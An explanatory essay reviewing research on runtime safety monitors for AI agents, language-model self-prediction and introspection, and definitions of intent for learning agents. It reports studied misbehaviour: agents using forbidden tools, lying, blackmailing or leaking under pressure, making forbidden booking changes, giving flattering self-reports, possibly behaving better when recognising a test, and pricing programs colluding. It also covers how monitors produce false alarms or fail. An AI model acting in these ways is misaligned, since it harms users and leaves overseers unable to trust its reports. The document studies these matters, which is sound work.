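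Published results can look much better than this because researchers often test on data in which harm is common. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) assigns each step of a language-model agent's run to one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. It counts how often recorded runs move from one level to another and uses these frequencies to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. The counts combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so the monitor doesn't need a separate model of either. *ProbGuard* (2025) also treats an agent and its environment as a system that moves between states at random.

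Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. About nine in ten alarms were real because 38 of the 72 test runs were violations. But if only 10 in 10,000 episodes were harmful, the same rates would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms and about 9 real ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

It's also unclear how much the monitor learned about individual runs. Across the study's 357 runs, violations occurred in every communication task, 80% of data-handling tasks, and only 3% to 4% of debugging and system administration tasks. Someone who flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs. The resulting detection rate of 97% and false alarm rate of 12% are about the same as the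 monitor's.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing runs. For each task, a language model wrote one run that ends in an unethical act and one that doesn't. A monitor sees only the harmless-looking steps that come before the act. People scored an average F1 of 0.907, though the researchers had removed annotators who scored below 0.3. A probe on the activations of a language model that read the runs scored 0.774. Three models built as safety filters scored between 0.175 and 0.261.

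A monitor that flags every run scores 0.667 when half the runs are unethical. One small language model got exactly this score in all five subject areas, and all three safety filters scored lower. If only one run in a thousand were unethical, flagging every run would score about 0.002. The paired design fairly tests whether a monitor can tell similar runs apart, but the scores don't show what share of its alarms would be correct in real use.

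Chung and colleagues also warn about false alarms, which matter most when someone stops the agent because of a prediction. In the example with 10 harmful episodes, stopping on every alarm interrupts about 11 harmless episodes for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if the harm is a fatal crash and each interruption lasts a minute, but probably not if the harm is a damaged box and each interruption shuts down the warehouse for an hour.

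Even if most alarms are false, they justify a closer look, because an episode with an alarm is still about 80 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. If a slower second check also catches 90% of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first predictor's, both checks will flag about 8 harmful episodes and 1 harmless one. Almost 90% of the remaining alarms are then real, but the two checks together miss 2 of the 10 harmful episodes instead of 1. The agent must also be able to wait safely while the second check runs, which a self-driving car at a junction may not be able to do.

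A fall in violations doesn't prove that the predictions were accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested a guard that blocks an agent's actions when a world model predicts a risk. With one language model as the agent, the guard raised the safety score on computer tasks from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers inverted the predictions, the safety score rose further, to 90.1, but the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

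Stopping the agent also removes the evidence of whether the alarm was right, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next. *The Agent Knew* points out that a single-turn test can't show whether the monitor prevented a violation or only postponed it. To measure how much legitimate work a monitor blocks, researchers also need a matching version of each task in which the same action is allowed.

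## Can language models trained by reinforcement learning predict their own behaviour?

Suppose the warehouse manager replaces the robot's policy with a language model, which reads a description of the robot's surroundings and writes commands such as "drive east". Unlike the Q-learning robot, the model can write an answer when the manager asks in plain words whether the robot will use the north aisle within its next twenty moves. But the answer may be wrong, and even if it is correct, an outside observer might have been able to work it out too.

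### A text predictor turned into an agent

Developers usually train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This teaches it a lot about the world, because knowing what a compactor does to a crate makes it easier to predict a sentence about a crate in a compactor. In the second stage, which is reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, people or automatic tests score them, and an algorithm, usually one related to REINFORCE, makes the high-scoring responses more probable.

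The second stage of a language model's training is model-free, but the network can already predict many things when that stage begins. Ashton and Franklin's description of an agent that merely looks up its next action therefore does not fit language models well.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) treats a language model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word. The model mostly avoids the Q-learning agent's problem of having no way to predict the next state, because its next state is always the old text plus the word it just wrote. It can therefore predict its own answer by writing a draft of it. This stops working when the model controls a robot or runs commands, because the environment then adds its own text, such as "aisle blocked", which the model has to guess.

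Writing a draft also takes as much work as answering, and anyone with access to the model could produce one. Researchers have therefore mostly asked whether a model can predict itself without a draft, and whether it does so better than an outsider. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching how they behave.

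### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own very short outputs. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction for the second character of its output is "u". Asking for a property kept the model from simply completing the sentence, and the researchers didn't allow any written reasoning.

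The models were poor at this until the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task then rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To find out whether the models had privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first one and compared the two:

| Model to be predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
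| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama predicted its own. Training GPT-4o on more examples barely helped, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o model that they had already trained to predict its own behaviour. They trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model instead simulates itself. To predict the second letter of its answer, for example, early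 layers of the network would work out the answer "Fuji", and later layers would pick out the "u".

Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The models couldn't beat simple guessing when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response. A network may be able to work out one word internally before it answers, but probably not a whole story. Self-prediction also gave no advantage on a question more relevant to safety, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

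### The objection that similar models predict each other

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that Binder and colleagues' models needed special training, and that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways. Llama may predict its own behaviour better simply because the other models in the comparison are less similar to it. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, which shows that neither was just the better predictor, but similarity could still explain the advantage in both cases.

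A fairer comparison would use a near twin, such as a model with the same design and training data that started from different random weights. Song, Mahowald and Hu included such pairs among 21 openly available models. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities it gave to a correct sentence and a similar incorrect one, then asked it which sentence was better. If models had privileged access, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than its twin's. The researchers found no such effect. Even within one model, the answers and the probabilities agreed only weakly, although both usually favoured the correct sentence.

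This weakens the case for privileged access in ordinary models, but it doesn't show that Binder and colleagues' trained models lacked it. The 21 models had no training in predicting themselves, and knowledge of grammar is quite different from knowledge of future behaviour. Training two nearly identical models to predict each other would test the objection more directly.

A second test concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. But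 the test was hard, because software normally applies the temperature to the network's output, so the network has no direct record of it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. They compare weaker forms of self-report to a patient who correctly announces a fever after reading a thermometer that anyone else could have read.

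### Newer evidence of self-knowledge

Naphade and colleagues found that, without special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021; a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time). The tasks in their benchmark include predicting the first to tenth word of a response and identifying which of several similar questions led to a response the model had written. The comparison doesn't use nearly identical models, so the objection about similarity still applies.

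They also had GPT-5.2 predict, without reasoning first, how it would resolve ethical dilemmas after written reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. When Naphade and colleagues examined a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction made the network spread its attention over more of the dilemma, which they think leads to a more careful analysis. If so, that analysis may explain why GPT-5.2's predictions were closer, without the model foreseeing its own reasoning or having any special knowledge of itself.

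In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they can't have inferred it from their own text.

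Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable", and it concerns what is happening in the network at that moment. A model could detect a current representation of capital letters and still be unable to predict what it will do when a customer argues with it tomorrow. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

### Predicting tendencies across many situations

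A manager deciding whether to trust an agent cares more about how often it will lie, or use a tool it has been told not to use, than about the second letter of its next answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own tendencies of this kind. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each frontier model with and without a reasoning step, for twelve entries in all.

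The nine evaluations covered:

- demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- making forbidden changes to bookings as an airline's agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
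- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die to protect a goal

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, for instance, each exam subject is a condition, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the predictions don't help rank the conditions. A constant prediction, such as "never" for every subject, scores 0.

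A good score alone wouldn't demonstrate self-knowledge. If every assistant gives in more easily on law than on arithmetic, a model could predict its own behaviour from what it has read about assistants. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared each model's predictions about itself with three alternatives: answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", other models' predictions about themselves, and the average of the other models' measured rates.

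| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Description of the test, question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the test, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions, question about itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a separate model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, question about the model itself | 0.24 |
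| The exact test items, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, with no question asked | 0.53 |

When the models were asked directly, their answers barely predicted which situations would make them misbehave. Showing them the exact items improved the predictions (0.24), but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well (0.28, a difference within the margin of error). Each model's answers correlated almost as strongly with the other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

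The models differed little on the exam questions, where they all found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation there was specific to a model, compared with about 97% for forbidden changes to airline bookings. Other models' behaviour didn't help predict a model's booking changes (the correlation was −0.09), so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions considerably. Yet the correlation was only 0.01 for direct self-reports and 0.11 for predictions from the exact items.

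Predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's behaviour after the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour. This small remaining correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the items well, which a model can do without knowing anything about itself.

### A flattering answer

Asking about "you" did change the rates that models predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

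The self-reports were also too low. On the test of forbidden tools, the average prediction was 42 points below the measured rate.

Models seem to treat the two questions differently. A model tends to answer the question about itself by stating a policy ("I would not") and giving exactly 0%, but it tends to estimate a frequency when the question is about AI agents in general. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about agents in general. A manager who asks the warehouse model whether it would ever ignore a stop signal may therefore get a statement of policy instead of the prediction they need.

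### Larger models and longer tasks

The frontier models' direct self-reports did not clearly predict their behaviour better than the smaller models' did. On four text-only tests, their correlation with behaviour was 0.02 higher (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible. When shown the exact test items, the frontier models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that they had mainly got better at predicting assistants in general.

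Correlation can't measure whether a model correctly predicts that it will never do something. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail test, in 24 conditions with 20 runs each. A prediction of "I would not" would have been right every time, but Blandfort and Pawar had to leave these results out because the behaviour didn't vary. They also couldn't rule out that the models may have recognised the test and behaved better than they would in real use.

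The other important limit is that in the four evaluations with long, multi-step tasks, the "exact items" showed only the opening state. The model saw the customer's first message but not how the customer would respond to each refusal. To predict its rate, it also had to predict the rest of the conversation, which is the same difficulty the Q-learning robot had. A poor prediction on these tests could therefore come from not knowing how customers would respond.

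The five single-turn evaluations don't have this problem, because the model sees everything that defines the condition. The published correlations for those five average about 0.31 for questions about the model itself and 0.37 for questions about AI agents in general. So the generic question did at least as well even when the model didn't have to forecast a conversation.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method closer to the simulations that worked well in Sokoban. They had another language model write new scenarios from the description of each test, ran the model under study in them, and used its behaviour there as the prediction. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.14 with actual behaviour. The correlation reached 0.56 on the blackmail test, but fell to 0.27 when the scenarios were written with access to the real prompts. The scenario-writing model then copied the prompts'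 format, a session with an email inbox, but usually left out the pressure that had led models to misbehave, which is harder to reproduce than the rules of Sokoban.

### The fixed-point problem

Developers could train a model to describe itself correctly. But the same network weights produce both the model's behaviour and its answers about itself, so training on the answers can change the behaviour too.

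Suppose a model abandons a correct answer in 40 out of 100 conversations, and its developers train it to answer "40" when someone asks how often it does this. After the training, it does so in only 30, so its answer is wrong, although it was right about the original model. The developers could instead train the original model to answer "30", but that would change its behaviour by a different amount.

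To see where this leads, suppose that training the original model to answer p makes it give up 20 + p/4 times in 100:

| Round | Answer it learns to give | Behaviour after training | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27.5 | about 26.9 | about 0.6 |

The process settles at about 26.7, a fixed point, where the answer and the behaviour agree. It doesn't always reach one. If training the model to answer p made it give up 70 − p times, the answer "40" would lead to a rate of 30 and "30" would lead to 40. The developers would keep alternating between the two, even though "35" would have been correct.

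Blandfort and Pawar ran one such round with four models. Each model had to predict how much more often it endorses a kind of behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". All four became better at this on new topics. The training changed Gemma's behaviour by only 0.05 on average, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well (correlations of 0.94 and 0.95). Llama's behaviour changed by 0.27, and its two correlations differed by about 0.2. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama's predictions after training partly describe its behaviour before training. But going by the labels in their table, the predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old, so this effect may be weaker than they suggest.

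The models also learned a narrow skill. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, its accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed much the same pattern.

This partly reconciles the two studies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network already computes something about its next response while it processes a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. The weights also determine how often the model responds a certain way across hundreds of situations, much as a competent policy can encode facts about the environment, but no single pass through the network computes that rate. This is a hypothesis, which they didn't test by looking inside the networks. It would also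 explain why the model that Binder and colleagues altered could follow the change in its own behaviour. A model that simulates its next answer uses its current weights, so its predictions don't go out of date when the weights change, as a memorised rate would.

### Acting as if a weaker player will take over

A language model can also be wrong about its own future actions when nobody has asked it to predict them. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show that when an agent is made by having a model predict what a successful player would do next, it may choose its moves as if someone less competent will make the later ones. They call this error predictor-policy incoherence.

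In one example game, the player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A diamond is the best first move if the player goes on to pick two more.

Now suppose the predictor has learned from players who chose at random. After a first diamond, these players picked two more only a quarter of the time, so they won less often than those who started with a heart. Among the winners, one third had started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A predictor that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But when it starts with a diamond, it always picks two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. Starting with a diamond is therefore the better move for the predictor, but it usually starts with a heart because the random players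 made mistakes after a first diamond that it wouldn't make.

The predictor has made no error about its training data, so a larger model or more of the same data wouldn't help. Training it on its own games does. In those games, a first diamond always wins, so diamonds are more common among the winners than before. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Agent | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
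| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor that imitates their winners | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round on its own games | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that, for games of limited length, repeating this process leads to the best possible play and removes the incoherence in the limit. They also tested it on noughts and crosses, using a small network that learned from all 255,168 possible games and imitated winners. After two rounds of training on its own games, the network's average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Its measured incoherence when moving first fell after one round but ended slightly above where it had started. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but the experiment shows better play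 more clearly than it shows better self-prediction.

A related error affects what an agent expects its actions to do. Suppose an expert trader buys and sells on private information and always makes a profit. A model that sees only the trades learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When it trades for itself without that information, it has to guess, but it still predicts a profit every time. Earlier researchers had described this error, and Douglas and colleagues reproduced it in a game about opening a padlock. Training the model on its own attempts cut their measure of the error from 1.39 to 0.18.

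Reinforcement learning from human ratings also trains a language model on its own outputs, so Douglas and colleagues expect it to reduce both errors. They haven't tested this on full-sized language models. Even if they are right, the training would improve the model's choices, which could come to fit its later moves without the model being able to describe those moves. Blandfort and Pawar's models were fully trained assistants, and they still described their own tendencies no better than those of AI agents in general.

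## Can an agent act intentionally without foreseeing the result?

Suppose a manager finds a customer's records crushed in a compactor. The robot's log shows what the robot did, but not whether it destroyed the records intentionally, by accident, or as a known side effect of clearing the aisle.

Under the law, some conduct is wrong only because of the intent behind it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of spoofing, in which a trader places orders she intends to cancel in order to mislead the market about supply or demand. A trader who places the same orders and cancels them only because she changed her mind has not spoofed. If a trading program can't have intentions, nobody can prove that it spoofed.

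Ashton and Franklin argue that a model-free agent can act intentionally, even though they hold that it can't predict what its actions will change. Whether they are right depends on what intention requires.

### Definitions of intention

Ashton and Franklin start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. On his account, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if:

- she wants the result,
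- she believes that her action might bring it about, and
- she acts because of that belief.

Duff also offers a test of failure, under which a person intends only those effects whose absence would, as she sees it when she acts, make her action a failure. Someone who drives to a shop for milk has failed if she comes home without it, but not if her tyres haven't worn down, so she didn't intend to wear them down.

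Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, study how ordinary people use the word. In their account, people judge that an agent did X intentionally if the agent's attitude towards X caused X in the usual way. An attitude is the positive or negative value the agent places on an outcome. Attitudes cause outcomes in the usual way when they and the agent's beliefs together determine how good each action looks, and the agent chooses on that basis.

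Quillien and German use an example to show why the result must come about in the usual way. A king's advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would like a bridge, and they build it without asking him. His wish led to the bridge, but not through any decision he made, so he didn't build it intentionally. Quillien and German also conclude that the agent must believe the action has some chance of causing the result, though the chance can be very small.

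Ashton's definition comes from criminal law, mainly English and American. An agent directly intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently,
- it can observe or infer the result,
- by its own estimate, its action can cause the result, and
- it aims at the result.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Direct intent also covers the means, the intermediate results the agent must bring about to reach its end.

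An agent obliquely intends a side effect if, by its own estimate, the side effect is almost certain to follow from the action, or would be if the agent achieved its aim. Ashton illustrates this with a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The payout is his end, the destruction of the plane is his means, and the passengers' deaths are a side effect. If the bomb has a 10% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but he still obliquely intends their deaths because he knows they will almost certainly die if his plan works.

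Ashton also allows for an "implicit aim", which exists whenever the agent estimates that another available action was less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this clause makes the passengers' deaths directly intended, since leaving the bomb at home would have been less likely to kill them. The clause could therefore undermine the distinction between means and side effects in the rest of the definition.

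Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, draw that line with a thought experiment about substitution. An agent that chose action a intended outcome o if some alternative a′ would have been just as good for it, had a′ been guaranteed to cause o as well:

U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

Here U is the total utility the agent expects. When an agent acts for several reasons at once, o can be a set of outcomes, but the set must not contain unnecessary outcomes.

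In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 60, so the fire brings him 40 and doing nothing brings him 0. If he were guaranteed the payout anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, more than the fire's 40, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were guaranteed to burn anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The definition covers only direct intent, so it excludes the car's destruction even though Bob knew the car would burn.

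These calculations use the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend that death because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version for observers who can't inspect an agent's beliefs. The observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximises its utility under every such change to the environment, and departs from its default behaviour only when doing so brings strictly more utility.

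All these definitions except the behavioural one require the agent to have its own belief or estimate about what its action might cause.

### Ashton and Franklin's argument

Ashton and Franklin try to show that a model-free agent satisfies Duff's three conditions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the designer rewards the agent for X more than for other outcomes, the agent can be said to desire X.
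2. If action φ brings about X more often than other actions during training, the algorithm makes φ more probable. This stands in for the belief that φ might bring about X.
3. After training, the agent acts on the policy that this experience formed, so it acts because of that belief.
4. The agent therefore does φ with the intention of bringing about X.

Reward is a less reliable stand-in for desire than the argument assumes, because the same reward can produce agents with different aims. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers rewarded an agent for getting the coin, then put the coin somewhere else, and the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent never intended to get the coin, because it kept running even with the coin directly in front of it. Another agent, trained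 with the same reward but with coins in many places, did change its route when the researchers moved the coin.

The part of the argument about belief is even weaker. Ashton and Franklin themselves write that "perhaps we are stretching belief too far", since an agent with no model doesn't know that X is possible from its current state.

Calling a value in the robot's Q-table a belief about the result stretches the word "belief". The robot's value for driving east to the packing station is 9, and it would still be 9 if the next cell held a waste chute that gave a reward of 10 for a box. A belief has to be about something, and nothing in the number 9 makes it about packing stations instead of chutes.

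Ashton and Franklin also cite the folk and legal definitions, but in shortened forms that make it easier to attribute intention. They leave out Quillien and German's condition that the attitude must cause the result in the usual way, through the agent's beliefs. They require the action to "foreseeably" cause the result, but they don't specify that the result must be foreseeable by the agent's own estimate. This makes the requirement easier to meet, because somebody else can always foresee that the robot will reach the packing station. Ashton's original paper lists the ability to predict results with one's own causal model among the requirements for intent, and notes that model-free algorithms may not explicitly predict any result.

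This objection applies fully only to agents that contain no predictions. The Sokoban agent DRC encodes in its memory where the boxes will go and acts on that information, so it has something much closer to a belief.

### A test based on disappointment

In one of their replies, Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for disappointment in agents that have a value function. They don't develop the idea, but it fits Duff's test of failure, and Q-learning already contains a natural measure of disappointment, which is the difference between what a move turned out to be worth and the value stored for it in the table. The learning rule uses this difference to correct the table after every move.

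A negative gap means things went worse than expected. If the robot sets down a box at the station and gets nothing instead of 10, the gap is −10. The test can also detect means to a reward. If the robot tries to drive east to the station but its wheels slip and it stays where it is, the move is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of the expected 9. The gap is −0.9, even though no reward was due on that move.

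The test also gives a sensible result for the crushed records. If the compactor had failed to start and the crate had survived, the robot would have delivered its parcel at the same time and received the same reward. The gap would have been 0, so destroying the crate was not the robot's aim.

But the gap measures how far the reward falls short of what was expected, not which result was missing. If the box falls off the table and a faulty sensor still gives the robot a reward of 10, the delivery has failed without any shortfall in reward. The gap is also small when a long shot fails. An action with a 1% chance of earning a reward of 10 has a value of 0.1, so failure produces a gap of only −0.1, yet by Duff's test a distant assassin who misses has failed completely.

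An observer could fix the problem with long shots by comparing the reward after success with the reward after failure, here a difference of 10. That comparison requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, so somebody outside the agent has to supply a model. The test also doesn't cover an agent that has only a policy, because such an agent has no expected value for the result to fall short of.

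### Judging the agent together with its training

Ashton and Franklin also reply that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. A person's intent depends on how she saw the world when she formed her plan, and the closest thing a model-free agent has to a view of the world is the data that produced its policy.

On this proposal, the value 9 is about the packing station because deliveries there produced it, a connection the number alone doesn't provide. The proposal also handles a change in the warehouse well. If the company installed the compactor after training, the robot had learned to put crates on ordinary floor, so by this standard it didn't intend to crush anything.

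Defining an agent's intentions by its training history leads to odd results when two robots have identical value tables. Suppose one trained with a packing station and the other with a waste chute that gave the same reward. The first then intends to deliver the box and the second intends to throw it away, yet they will behave identically in any new building. Their intentions therefore don't help predict what they will do. A court might accept this account, but it would be of little use to a manager who wants to prevent the next accident.

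The training data may also contain facts that the agent didn't keep. If the compactor was already running in the simulator and crushed crates carried no penalty, the training data include hundreds of crushed crates, but the finished table has no record of them. Oblique intent depends on what the agent considers almost certain when it acts. A court could say that the robot obliquely intended the damage only if it treated a record in the company's archive as the robot's present knowledge.

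Ashton and Franklin draw support from the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional, as when a driver turns into her own street without thinking. But his account requires that she either has a conscious intention now or consciously formed a relevant one in the past, as she did when she decided to live there and worked out the way home. The Q-learning robot does not meet this requirement, because only its designers ever consciously aimed at deliveries.

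The proposal therefore works better as a description of what training selected for than as evidence that the trained agent has an intention.

### A thermostat

A thermostat switches on the heating when the temperature falls below 20°C. It has no beliefs or attitudes, and no choice in what it does, so it doesn't meet the conditions set by Duff, by Quillien and German, or by Ashton.

A thermostat passes the behavioural test. It leaves the heating off if another heater is guaranteed to keep the room at 20°C, so warming the room counts as intended. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems", and say that it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as maximising some utility.

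The test's result also depends on how the observer intervenes. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence also named the explosive in plain English, which may be why GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed.

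### A lever that no longer pays

A psychology experiment comes close to testing for the belief in Duff's definition. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever, so that the pellets lost their value. When he let the rats press the lever again, he gave them no pellets, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing led to.

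Rats that had earned 100 pellets now pressed less than rats whose pellets had kept their value. They had apparently combined the fact that the lever produces pellets with the fact that pellets are now bad. Rats that had earned 500 pellets kept pressing about as much as before, which psychologists call a habit. The textbook passage in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes habits as controlled by the stimuli that come before them, and goal-directed behaviour as controlled by its consequences.

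The rats with the habit didn't press in order to get a pellet, because they no longer wanted one. A Q-learning agent behaves like them however little it has trained. The value it assigns to pressing stays high until it presses and receives the new, lower reward. An agent with a successor representation could pass the test, since it can multiply how often it expects to visit each state by that state's new reward.

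Some people would still call a habit purposeful. A commenter on the same post mentions an agent that solves mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall. The agent seems to be heading for the exit, though it is hard to find a model in it. But if the exit became dangerous, the rule would still lead it there.

### Pricing programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The basic version had two sellers, each choosing among 15 prices. Each program's reward was its own profit, and its state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 states × 15 prices = 3,375 entries.

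After hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, the programs had learned to charge well above the competitive price, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate. Their average profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. If profits were 100 under competition and 150 under a cartel, the programs would typically have earned between 135 and 145.

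The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program lowered its price in response, and both gradually raised their prices again over the following rounds. A cartel deters cheating in the same way, with a temporary price war.

Neither program meets Ashton's conditions or Ward and colleagues' subjective definition for keeping its price high so that its rival will too, because nothing in its table predicts the rival's next price. The result of the behavioural test depends on whether the agent is a program with a fixed table or one that goes on learning. If an observer guarantees that the rival will charge the high price whatever happens, a program with a fixed table receives the same state as before and charges the same price. A program that goes on learning should find that undercutting now brings more profit and no price war, and then change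 its behaviour. That change would count as evidence that it had kept its price high as a means of keeping the rival's price high.

Later work gives a reason to doubt that second answer. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that such results can come from programs that haven't explored enough, rather than from any sophisticated strategy. Such a program might never find out that undercutting is profitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when the programs also updated their values for prices they hadn't charged, using what those prices would have earned. That takes knowledge of demand, which is part of a world model, so in this market the programs with more knowledge of consequences did less harm.

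### A recommender that changes tastes

Ashton and Franklin's example is a recommender system that maximises engagement. They suggest it might intend to alter its users' preferences if doing so is necessary for the engagement it achieves. If the change in preferences contributes nothing to engagement, it is only a side effect.

The substitution test shows the difference. Suppose the recommender fills a user's first week with angry political clips, and that this gives him a lasting taste for them. The alternative is a first week of mixed clips, which leaves his tastes alone. The table gives the hours he watches in two imaginary versions of the case:

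| | Tastes matter later | Tastes don't matter later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angry clips, both weeks | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Mixed clips, both weeks | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Mixed clips, with the change in tastes guaranteed | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

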